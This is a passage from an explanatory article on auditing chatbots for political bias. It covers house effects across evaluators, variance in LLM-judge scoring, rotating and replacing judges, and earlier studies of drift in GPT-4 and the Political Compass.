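The scores also lean towards agreement. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, perhaps because some prompts meant to be neutral favoured one side, such as one asking for an argumentative essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals have opposite political aims.

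Grok took the conservative side on both questions in the same pair, scoring −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on repeal, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain its answers. It also supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the others averaged close to zero. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the party distances because they hold the questions and the judge constant. They still depend on a single judge, whose labels the researchers had not finished checking against human coders.

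The party system also affects the answer. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar test in the United States placed every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. A position considered centrist in Sweden, which has higher taxes and a larger welfare state, may be considered left-wing in the United States.

On PoliticsBench's scale, zero lies to the right of what its judges treated as neutral. The judges score each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five that the researchers class as liberal and five as conservative. The calculation subtracts 10 from each score, multiplies the result by a weight (such as +1.125 for egalitarianism and −1.125 for attachment to tradition) and adds the ten products. In a calibration test, the judges gave a deliberately balanced text an average of +15.5, which is on the liberal side of zero.

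The paper gives three overall scores for Grok: −7.81, −17.84 and −22.7. The first is the best supported. Its standard deviation is 30.83 across 20 scenarios, which gives a standard error of 30.83/√20 = 6.9 and reproduces the paper's p-value of 0.27. Applying the weights to Grok's published trait scores gives −17.84, so this is also a real average, perhaps over different stages, but it has no margin of error. The −22.7 appears in one sentence and matches neither calculation.

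Grok's score of −7.81 is not reliably different from zero. Measured from the balanced text, however, Grok is 23 points to the right, more than three times its standard error, and the other seven models are 9 to 23 points to the left. One control text is weak evidence for where to put the midpoint, but the choice doesn't change the gaps between models, just as the choice of the constant c doesn't in Jackman's model.

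### The developer interface and the consumer app

林 reports that OpenAI disputed the relevance of Convovo's test, telling the news site TechCrunch that tests through the API do not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. Convovo's own evidence supports this, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer when the group asked them the same question.

The Princeton audit, less than two weeks later, also covered voting advice in the 2026 midterms. In a typical question, the user named the cost of living as their main concern and asked whom to support in the Texas Senate race. The question did not instruct ChatGPT to pick someone, and ChatGPT almost never did. In the earlier API test, which included such an instruction, GPT named a candidate in 78% of its answers. The two tests differed in both wording and access route. Convovo's check of the apps shows that the instruction alone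 was not enough to make ChatGPT name a candidate. Neither team tested the API without the instruction, so the effect of the wording on API answers is unknown. The two routes may also have served different model versions.

OpenAI's objection limits what Convovo's result can show about ChatGPT, but other companies build products on the API. Their customers may receive answers closer to those Convovo received, depending on the instructions those companies add.

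API access does not expose a bare model either. Convovo added no system prompt, yet every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens of input that the group could neither read nor remove. Web search also influenced the answers. IBTimes UK reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while OpenAI's model relied on Wikipedia and on outlets that have content agreements with OpenAI. In a follow-up test, Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT in 43. Because search and wording changed together, the test cannot separate their effects, but it does show that Grok's 92% result depended on the configuration.

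Search also makes the test harder to repeat, because the answers may change with news coverage of the candidates even if the provider changes nothing. Switching from the API to the app would be worse, because the app's refusals could make it look as if GPT had stopped favouring Democrats.

### Personalised answers

Most audits send each question from a blank account, but ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. In the Chalmers University of Technology announcement, Bruinsma called this a gap in the Swedish study. The Princeton group set out to measure the effect of earlier conversations.

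The audit recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent each question through their accounts four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Both judges saw the four answers together, in random order, without knowing which were generated with memory on.

To allow for chance variation, the researchers took the typical difference between answers with memory on and off, then subtracted the typical difference between two answers under the same setting. For example, if on-off pairs differed by 0.6 points on average and same-setting pairs by 0.5, memory would account for 0.1 points. They estimated the effect at 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

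The answers also moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. This is equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point. The evidence for this direction (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence that memory has some effect (p < 0.001), and the group describes its analysis as preliminary.

An average this small can hide larger changes for individuals. With memory off, one Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer that the judges rated 0. With memory on, the judges rated the answer −3, and it recommended the Democratic candidate. The audit found two outright recommendations, both with memory on.

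Personalisation is nevertheless far too weak to explain the disagreement between the audits, and it would hardly change an average across users. If a panel went from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans to 70% Republicans, a shift of 0.08 points per person would move the panel's average by about 0.03. Repeating the test on the same people is a bigger worry. Six months later, ChatGPT would have more of their conversations to draw on, and its answers could become more partisan without any new model or instruction. Turning memory off reduces the problem but does not make users anonymous, since the model can often still access their name and approximate location.

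### What the developers measure

AI companies publish political audits of their own models, and these have house effects too. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. It then scores each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

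OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models with the lowest bias scores. OpenAI refined the grader against reference answers it had written, which themselves scored above zero. The evaluation left out web search, which was on throughout Convovo's main test.

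OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It acknowledges that the figure is low partly because few conversations are politically slanted. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model treats opposing views equally, engaging with each in the same depth and with the same quality. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares pairs of responses to requests from opposite political sides. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists the resulting even-handedness scores: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

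Anthropic checked its grader against a competitor's model, GPT-5, on a subsample of 250 prompts. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between the two graders of 0.86 on even-handedness, 0.76 on acknowledging opposing views and 0.82 on refusals. The graders therefore mostly ranked the responses alike. The correlations don't rule out a constant difference, because a grader that scored every response 10 points higher than another would still correlate perfectly with it.

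Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as unequal treatment, which the two graders judged differently.

Both companies use their definitions in training as well as in testing. A better score on a company's own evaluation may therefore mean that the model has learned what scores well on it and has improved less on other kinds of questions. An outside audit with different questions could detect this if the auditor had also tested the earlier model.

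### Whether Grok has moved to the right

The audits invite a story about Grok. *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a study by the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer of models released by late summer 2025. According to Stanford GSB, the university's business school, they put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. The raters judged a Grok model the most left-wing of all. Later results look very different:

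| Grok version | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Released by late summer 2025 | Stanford GSB | Most left-wing model, according to human raters |
| Grok 4 | Anthropic | 96% even-handed |
| Grok-4.1 | Khetan and Khetan | −7.81, slightly right of zero |
| Grok 4.3 | Bruinsma and colleagues | More conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender |
| Grok 4.7 | Convovo | Republican in 92% of major-party choices |

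Grok's politics may well have shifted, and xAI has changed the chatbot's instructions more than once. But every row has a different evaluator as well as a different version, so the five results would also fit an unchanged Grok and five evaluators with different house effects. Jackman's pollsters overlapped in time and polled repeatedly, while each evaluator here appears only once.

Comparing models within an audit is more informative, because a house effect that applies equally to all models cancels out. Grok scored to the right of OpenAI's model in PoliticsBench, in Convovo's test and on the most divisive issues in the Swedish study. In the Stanford study it had been to the left of every other model. This reversal is better evidence of change than the scores, although OpenAI's models also changed in the meantime. The reversal could still be misleading if a test affects Grok differently from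 other models, as the web search in Convovo's test may have done. Researchers could check directly by putting the 30 Stanford questions to Grok 4.7 and having one group of raters judge the new answers mixed with the stored ones from 2025.

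## How much of a score comes from the prompt and the judge

Having one group of raters score old and new answers together keeps the standard the same for both, but it does not show how much the result depends on that group or on the instructions they received. An auditor can find out by changing the judge and the wording and measuring how far the scores move. Messing's method for this, Total Evaluation Error, splits the variation in an audit's scores among its sources and then predicts the error of a planned audit.

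### Splitting the variation

Suppose three judges rate four of a chatbot's answers from 0 (left-wing) to 10 (right-wing).

| Answer on | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Policing | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Abortion | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Immigration | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Some of the variation comes from the answers, since the one on taxes is further right than the one on immigration. Some comes from the judges' house effects, with A scoring 1 point above the overall average and C 1 point below it. These two patterns don't explain all of the variation. The abortion answer averages 4 and A usually adds 1, so we would expect A to score it 5, but A scored it 7. We would expect A to score the immigration answer 4, but A scored it 2. The gap between the expected and actual scores is the item-by-judge interaction, the part of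 a score that depends on the combination of answer and judge.

The variance of the 12 scores, meaning their average squared distance from 5, is 4.17. Its variance components are 2.5 (60%) from differences between answers, 0.67 (16%) from differences between judges and 1.0 (24%) from the interaction. With only one score in each cell, the interaction also includes chance, because judge A might have given the abortion answer a 5 on another attempt. Having every judge score every answer several times separates the interaction from chance.

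### Predicting the error of a planned audit

A decision study uses the components to predict how precise an audit would be with different numbers of answers and judges. Averaging divides each component by the number of separate draws being averaged, so adding answers shrinks the answer component, adding judges shrinks the judge component, and adding either shrinks the interaction. If the three judges are a random sample of those the auditor might have used, the table above implies the following.

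| Answers | Judges | Variance from answers | Variance from judges | Variance from interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.667 | 0.010 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| 33 | 3 | 0.076 | 0.222 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.222 | 0.003 | 0.50 |

If one judge scores every answer, collecting ten times as many answers barely reduces the standard error. Three judges scoring the same 33 answers make about as many judgments as one judge scoring 100, but the standard error is a third lower.

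Messing's formula also covers wording and chance. For N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, the error variance of the average is:

σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(N·V) + σ²(item × judge)/(N·M) + σ²(wording × judge)/(V·M) + σ²(chance)/(N·V·M·R)

Two similar terms cover temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Messing treats the judge as a deliberate choice rather than a random draw, so the formula omits the judge's overall offset, which Messing reports separately. An auditor who wants a result that would hold for other judges has to divide that offset by M and add it back to the formula.

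The variance components have to come from a pilot, which can be small. In one of Messing's tests, a pilot of 4,050 calls to the judges cost $16 and ranked the main sources of variance in the same order as a full run of 54,000 calls. The pilot was less reliable at predicting the error. Its prediction was within 6% of the full run's for one scoring method but about 25% too low for another.

### A safety test with 50,760 judgements

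In Messing's safety test, the largest source of disagreement was the item-by-judge interaction, meaning that the differences between judges' scores varied from item to item. Each item was a prompt and one model's answer. The test used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a public benchmark that covers hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Four chatbots answered every prompt: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 items.

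Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled each of 141 items safe or unsafe, eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

The item-by-judge interaction made up 44% of the variance, while the wording of the instructions and the temperature each made up less than 5%. The judges called 94% of answers safe and were unanimous on most items. They disagreed about a small group of borderline answers, for example over whether a refusal was adequate. When any one judge was left out, the interaction still made up 33% to 45% of the variance, so no single judge was responsible. Stronger judges did not agree more. In a separate check, the interaction's share was 24% for the original three judges and 61% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

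According to the decision study, doubling the number of items would cut the error variance by 38.7%, relying on one judge would raise it by 106%, and adding five more repeats would change it by less than 0.1%. Doubling the items would have halved the variance if all of it shrank with the number of items, so the smaller reduction implies that nearly a quarter of it came from sources that more items do not reduce.

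Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

Messing warns against applying these percentages to other tests, because they depend on the base rate (here, the 94% of answers labelled safe) and on the scale of measurement. The main analysis measures differences in percentage points, while an alternative uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers labelled safe. Going from 50% to 54% adds 0.16 to the log-odds, but going from 94% to 98% adds 1.14, because the share of unsafe answers falls by two-thirds. Log-odds therefore magnify the judges' disagreements when nearly every answer is labelled safe.

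| Source | Share, in percentage points | Share, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge interaction | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Chance | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Differences between categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Item-by-wording interaction | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Other | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The interaction comes first on both scales, but "44%" is not a fixed property of language-model judges, or even of these three.

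### How a small share can become a large error

In another test, the same judges rated 150 political answers for conservatism from 1 to 5. Differences between answers on the same dimension of ideology made up 72.4% of the variance. The item-by-judge interaction, meaning how judges differed on particular answers, made up 12.8%. Judges' overall tendencies to rate higher or lower made up 1.7%, and wording less than 0.5%. A reader might conclude from these figures that any one judge is enough.

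Messing's results suggest that conventional confidence intervals are too narrow because they omit some sources of variation. For each of 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature, Messing calculated the conventional 95% interval from the 150 ratings and checked whether it contained the average over all 45. Only 49% of the intervals did, compared with 93% after Messing widened them to allow for the omitted sources. In the safety test, the figures were 80% and 93%. These rates measure agreement with the average of three judges, which may itself be wrong.

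Averaging over 150 items divides the 72.4% from differences between answers by 150, to about 0.5%, but leaves the 1.7% from the judge unchanged. One judge's offset therefore contributes over three times as much to the error of the average as the choice of answers does. An auditor should compare the components only after accounting for this effect of averaging.

The judge-related share of the variance also depends on the scoring method. It rose from 14.5% to 49.7% when Messing had the judges choose between pairs of answers instead of rating each one. Claude Haiku picked the answer labelled A in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini in 55% to 71%. Messing left the pairwise version out of the comparison of intervals because an average of such incompatible results is not a useful target.

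### When wording matters more

The wording of the judges' instructions had a small effect in the safety test, but the test covered only a narrow kind of change. A language model paraphrased the instructions so that all five versions meant the same thing, and Messing calls the estimate a lower bound. The test did not vary the questions that the four chatbots answered.

Less careful changes can have much larger effects. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Messing also cites Baumann and colleagues, who ran 2,361 hypothesis tests on data labelled by language models and found that changes in the model, prompt and settings led to wrong conclusions in 31% of them. Convovo's order to name one candidate is also a much bigger change than a paraphrase, because it gives the model a different task.

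The judge's effect on a score depends largely on whether the answer can be checked. Messing also tested models on 200 multiple-choice exam questions, which a program could score without a judge. Paraphrasing the question contributed 0.5% of the variance directly and 7.6% through its interaction with particular questions. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five judges score answers to 820 reasoning problems. Agreement between the judges was 0.87 on quantitative problems but 0.68 on problems about following constraints, which leave more to interpretation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Political slant has no answer key, so the judge will probably contribute a large share of the variance in an audit of it.

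If the prompt wording or the judge shifts every score by the same amount, that shift cancels when two waves are compared. A judge's leniency can also vary from item to item (the item-by-judge interaction), and this variation cancels only in part because each item includes the chatbot's answer. Even if the questions are identical, new answers in the second wave give the judge new borderline cases.

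### Rotating judges to save money

Using several judges need not multiply the cost. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose giving each answer to one judge and having the judges take turns. They model the score that judge ℓ gives to answer j on question i as a sum:

score = μ + αᵢ + βᵢⱼ + γₗ + ε

Here μ is the audited model's average score from the whole panel, αᵢ is the effect of the question, βᵢⱼ is the variation between repeated answers to it, γₗ is the judge's offset, and ε is everything left over, including interactions. The offsets add up to zero across the panel, so any bias that all the judges share stays in μ.

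If each judge scores the same number of answers, the offsets cancel in the average. Zhu and colleagues' estimates for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, show how much this helps. Its answers to 80 questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversation, received scores from 1 to 10. The variances were 0.238 for differences between answers to the same question, 0.503 for judges and 1.130 for the remainder. With five judge calls per question, or 400 in total, their formulas give these standard errors, leaving out the choice of questions, which affects every plan equally:

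| Plan | New answers per question | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 5 | 0.503 + (0.238 + 1.130)/400 | 0.71 |
| All five judges score the same answer | 1 | (5 × 0.238 + 1.130)/400 | 0.076 |
| A random judge scores each answer | 5 | (0.238 + 0.503 + 1.130)/400 | 0.068 |
| The judges take turns | 5 | (0.238 + 1.130)/400 | 0.058 |

Having all five judges score the same answer also cancels their offsets, but it uses calls that could have scored new answers. Rotation cancels the offsets while scoring a new answer with each call, so it takes the same number of calls as using a single judge.

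Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from a larger set of scores for five models. With five calls per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of samples, compared with 20% when the calls rotated among judges. With 50 calls per question, the single judge still differed from the panel in about half of samples.

Rotation also works with one call per question, with each of the five judges scoring 16 of the 80 questions. The auditor should shuffle the questions first, or one judge might get all those on immigration. In a repeated audit, it makes sense to send each question to the same judge every time, so that the judge's usual reaction to that topic may cancel out when the results are compared.

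### Replacing the judge

Providers retire and update models, so a long-running audit will eventually have to replace its judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, isolated the effect of a replacement by having different judges score the same answers. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They used four datasets with human labels. In three of them, with 419, 894 and 1,997 usable pairs, the judges chose the better of two answers. In the fourth, they rated 200 single answers.

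Yang and colleagues compared each judge with the next size or release, using only the pairs on which exactly one of the two judges matched the human label. If the new judge is no better, each judge should match the label on about half of these pairs. After correcting for the 18 tests they ran, they found a reliable gain only from the smallest Qwen3 to the next one up, and only on two datasets. On one of them, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax updates made a reliable difference, and none changed accuracy on the paired datasets by more than 2.2 points.

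Two judges can be equally accurate and still produce different totals, which makes that finding less reassuring for an audit of values. Suppose 50 of 100 answers lean right and the other 50 lean left. The old judge mislabels 10 right-leaning answers as left-leaning and reports a right-leaning share of 40%. The new judge mislabels 10 left-leaning answers as right-leaning and reports 60%. Both are 90% accurate, so a test of accuracy would find no difference between them, but the share the audit reports is 20 percentage points higher with the new judge.

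A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, but the order of the answers strongly biased them. When every pair appears in both orders, the answer shown first should win half the time. The rate was 12.5 points away from half for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.2 points away for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Moving to a cheaper judge from the same family can therefore introduce a bias the old judge did not have. A judge's performance on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on a second.

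### Measuring a judge's leniency

Patel and colleagues estimated how lenient each of their five judges was, using a form of item response theory. This method comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together, so that students who sat different papers can be compared. Their version adds the judge:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + ε

Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and y is the log-odds of that score. The model that wrote the answer has ability θ, and the problem has difficulty b. The multiplier a sets how sharply scores on that problem rise with ability. The judge's leniency is γ, and ε is the remaining error. The five judges' values of γ sum to zero, so they measure leniency relative to the panel average, just as pollsters' house effects are relative in a model without an election result.

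All five judges scored the answers of 53 model configurations. Gemini 3 Flash had a leniency of +0.560 logits (units of log-odds) and its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had −0.296, a gap of 0.856. If the newer judge gives an answer 50%, its log-odds are 0. Adding the gap raises them to 0.856, which converts to about 70%, so the older judge would score the answer about 20 percentage points higher. The difference is smaller near the top of the scale, where the older judge would give about 95.5% to an answer the newer one gives 90%.

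The typical gap is smaller than twenty points, however. The average raw scores of any two judges in the panel differed by at most 8.2 points. Many answers score close to 0 or 1, where a given gap in log-odds corresponds to few points, and small disagreements therefore look large in log-odds. Patel and colleagues pull scores slightly inwards because the log-odds of exactly 0 or 1 are infinite. After that adjustment, the difference between 0.95 and 1 is still about 4 logits.

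Even so, the leniency gap would distort a comparison over time. Without a correction, Gemini 3 Flash overstated the models' ability by 0.356 on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash understated it by 0.151. Replacing the first with the second would make the models look about 0.51 worse, which is more than the 0.45 difference between GPT-5.4 at its low and medium reasoning settings. Subtracting each judge's leniency reduces the discrepancy to 0.03.

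These corrections cover only the five judges in the study. A new judge's leniency is unknown until that judge has scored answers the others have also scored.

### Scoring the old answers again

The remedy is to keep the chatbot's old answers and have both judges score them. A pollster who changes method cannot interview last spring's voters again, but an auditor can re-score last spring's answers at any time. In the hypothetical headline about a chatbot that moved from 45% to 50% right-leaning between April and October, suppose that the evaluator also changed judges. Scoring both sets of answers with both judges might give:

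| | April answers | October answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 45% | 46% | +1 point |
| New judge | 49% | 50% | +1 point |

The headline compared the old judge's 45% with the new judge's 50%. Four of those five points came from the judge.

Re-scoring the same answers also measures the judge's effect more precisely than collecting new ones, because only the labels can differ. Suppose the new judge relabels 60 of 1,000 April answers from left to right and 20 from right to left. The net effect is 4 percentage points. If the answers are independent, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 for a difference between two separate sets of 1,000 answers.

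If the old judge is no longer available, the new one can score both sets of answers. This still measures the change, although the April figure will no longer match the published one. Either way, the evaluator must have saved the full answers, not just the scores. It is also best to remove the dates, mix the two sets and score them in one session, because a judge that runs on a provider's servers can change between sessions.

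The judge's raw replies are worth saving as well. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and the software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A. The researchers had not kept the replies, so they could not tell how much of the apparent effect of debate came from this rule.

### When one offset is not enough

Suppose instead that the old judge had given 45% in April and 50% in October, and the new judge 49% and 50%. The new judge's figure is 4 points higher for April and the same for October. Subtracting a single offset would then be a mistake, because the judge's effect depends on which version of the chatbot wrote the answers. The measured drift would be 5 points with the old judge and 1 point with the new one.

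Zhu and colleagues' scores contain real cases of this kind. The table compares the average marks that two judges gave five models on MT-Bench.

| Model scored | Judge: Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Effect of switching to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.68 | +0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.49 | +0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 8.52 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 7.26 | −0.61 |
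| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 5.99 | −2.03 |

An evaluator who switched from the Qwen judge to the Claude judge would report that three models had improved and two had declined, partly because Qwen favours its own answers. Leniency can also depend on the task. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but among the harshest on a test of mental health support. An offset estimated on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

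A fuller description of a judge gives its error rate for each kind of answer. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, use a confusion matrix, a table of how often a judge assigns each label to answers that truly deserve a given label. With two labels, it contains only two unknown numbers. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of right-leaning answers and wrongly labels 20% of left-leaning answers as right-leaning. If the true right-leaning share is p, the judge will report:

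0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

A true rise from 45% to 50% then appears as a rise from 51.5% to 55%. The direction is right, but the measured change is only 70% of the true one. Vossler and colleagues prove that with two labels, the order of the models can always be recovered if the judge does better than chance and makes the same errors on every model. The same reasoning applies to two versions of one chatbot.

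With three or more labels, that guarantee disappears. Suppose a judge sorts a chatbot's answers as follows:

| | Left | Balanced | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, as labelled | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| October, as labelled | 10% | 75% | 15% | +5 |

If the judge makes no errors, the chatbot has moved 5 points to the right. If the judge instead mislabels half of all right-leaning answers as balanced, the true right-leaning share is 60% in April and 30% in October. Its lead over the left-leaning share has then fallen from 30 points to 20, so the chatbot has moved 10 points to the left. The labels are equally consistent with both possibilities, and more answers labeled by the same judge would not show which is correct.

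When Vossler and colleagues allowed for a range of plausible judge errors, the rankings held up on some benchmarks but not on others. They also barred judges from scoring models of their own family. For a drift audit with a "balanced" category, the most direct check is to have people label a sample of answers from each wave and estimate the judge's errors separately for April and October. If the error rates differ, each wave's scores need their own correction.

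## Studies reporting that ChatGPT's politics changed

Many studies of whether ChatGPT's politics have changed use multiple-choice questionnaires, which need no judge because a program can read the model's choices. This removes the judge's errors, but a new version of a model may also agree less readily, refuse more often or choose milder options, and these changes can look like a change of opinion in the results. An early dispute about this problem concerned arithmetic.

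### The prime-number test of 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. A snapshot is a dated model version that the provider promises to keep under one identifier. In the first version of the study, they asked both snapshots whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March snapshot was right 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

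All 500 numbers in the study were prime, so "yes" was always the correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. In most cases, neither version checked for divisors. The March version would list the right candidates and then say, without dividing, that none divided the number. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

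Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the full set of 1,000, GPT-4's accuracy was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. Combining these totals with the original figures for primes gives approximate results for the composites alone:

| Test | March | June | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95 points |
| 500 composites | about 70% | about 100% | about +29 points |
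| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% | −33 points |

A test made only of composites would have shown GPT-4 getting much better.

The March version did better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's because many were easier. Chen and colleagues drew them at random, so about half or more were even, and the March version could recognise those. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30.

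Most of the remaining drop came from the June version of GPT-4 not following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about 4. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a gap of 9 points instead of 33.

A scoring rule can make an improvement look like a decline. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 programming problems and counted an answer as a success only if the code ran exactly as the model had written it. The success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After they removed everything that was not code, the March version's success rate was still 52%, and the June version's was 70%.

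### GPT-4 stops giving opinions

Chen and colleagues also asked the same snapshots 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June. For example, when asked in June whether the United States would become less important in the world, it replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. A political score for the June version would therefore be based on fewer than a quarter of the questions, and the model might lean differently on the rest.

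GPT-3.5 still answered nearly every question, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to see how much of this was chance. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

However, the 27% figure doesn't measure which way the changed answers moved. If half had moved left and half right, GPT-3.5's average position could have stayed the same. The repeat runs also used the same prompt each time, so they don't measure how many answers would have changed if the researchers had reworded the questions.

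### The Political Compass Test

Later studies measured direction with the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Respondents answer each of its 62 statements with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. The quiz converts the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *"Turning right"?*, gave an adapted version of the test to several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*, these included GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and GPT-3.5-turbo-1106. The last four digits are dates, 13 June and 6 November 2023. All versions scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the newer ones were further to the right, and the difference was statistically significant. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's political views are shifting right,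 a new analysis finds* reports that the shift appeared on both economic and social issues.

Liu and colleagues controlled for language and users' interactions with the model, and found no direct link between the shift and changes in the training data. They acknowledge that they could not isolate every outside influence. Their data came from more than 3,000 tests in total; Euronews (2025) incorrectly reported 3,000 for each model.

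Liu and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 completed questionnaires from one version. A computer draws 1,000 of them at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the average score, then repeats the procedure thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the confidence interval.

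That interval covers chance variation between runs but not the effects of whatever stays the same in every run, such as the wording of the statements, the instruction to choose an option and the choice of these 62 statements. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of 26 models on three questionnaires, found scores highly stable across repeated runs, so bootstrapped intervals will often be narrow even if the questions are poor.

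Statistical significance is also a low bar when a model has taken a test thousands of times. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, gave the Political Compass to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 100 times each. Their economic scores differed by 1.19 points. Using the published standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.43, the margin of error on that difference is:

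1.96 × √(0.78²/100 + 0.43²/100) = 0.17 points

With 1,000 runs of each model, the margin would shrink to about 0.06, so a difference of 0.1 points would be statistically significant. But the scale is 20 points long, and a small change of wording might have a larger effect.

### When milder answers look like a change of politics

The scores that Weber and colleagues found fit the story of a rightward shift, since GPT-4 was closer to the centre than GPT-3.5 on both scales. But the two models also differed in how strongly they answered:

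| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic score | −6.59 | −5.40 |
| Social score | −6.07 | −4.73 |
| Answers that agreed, mildly or strongly | 37% | 37% |
| Answers that used a "strongly" option | 31% | 3% |

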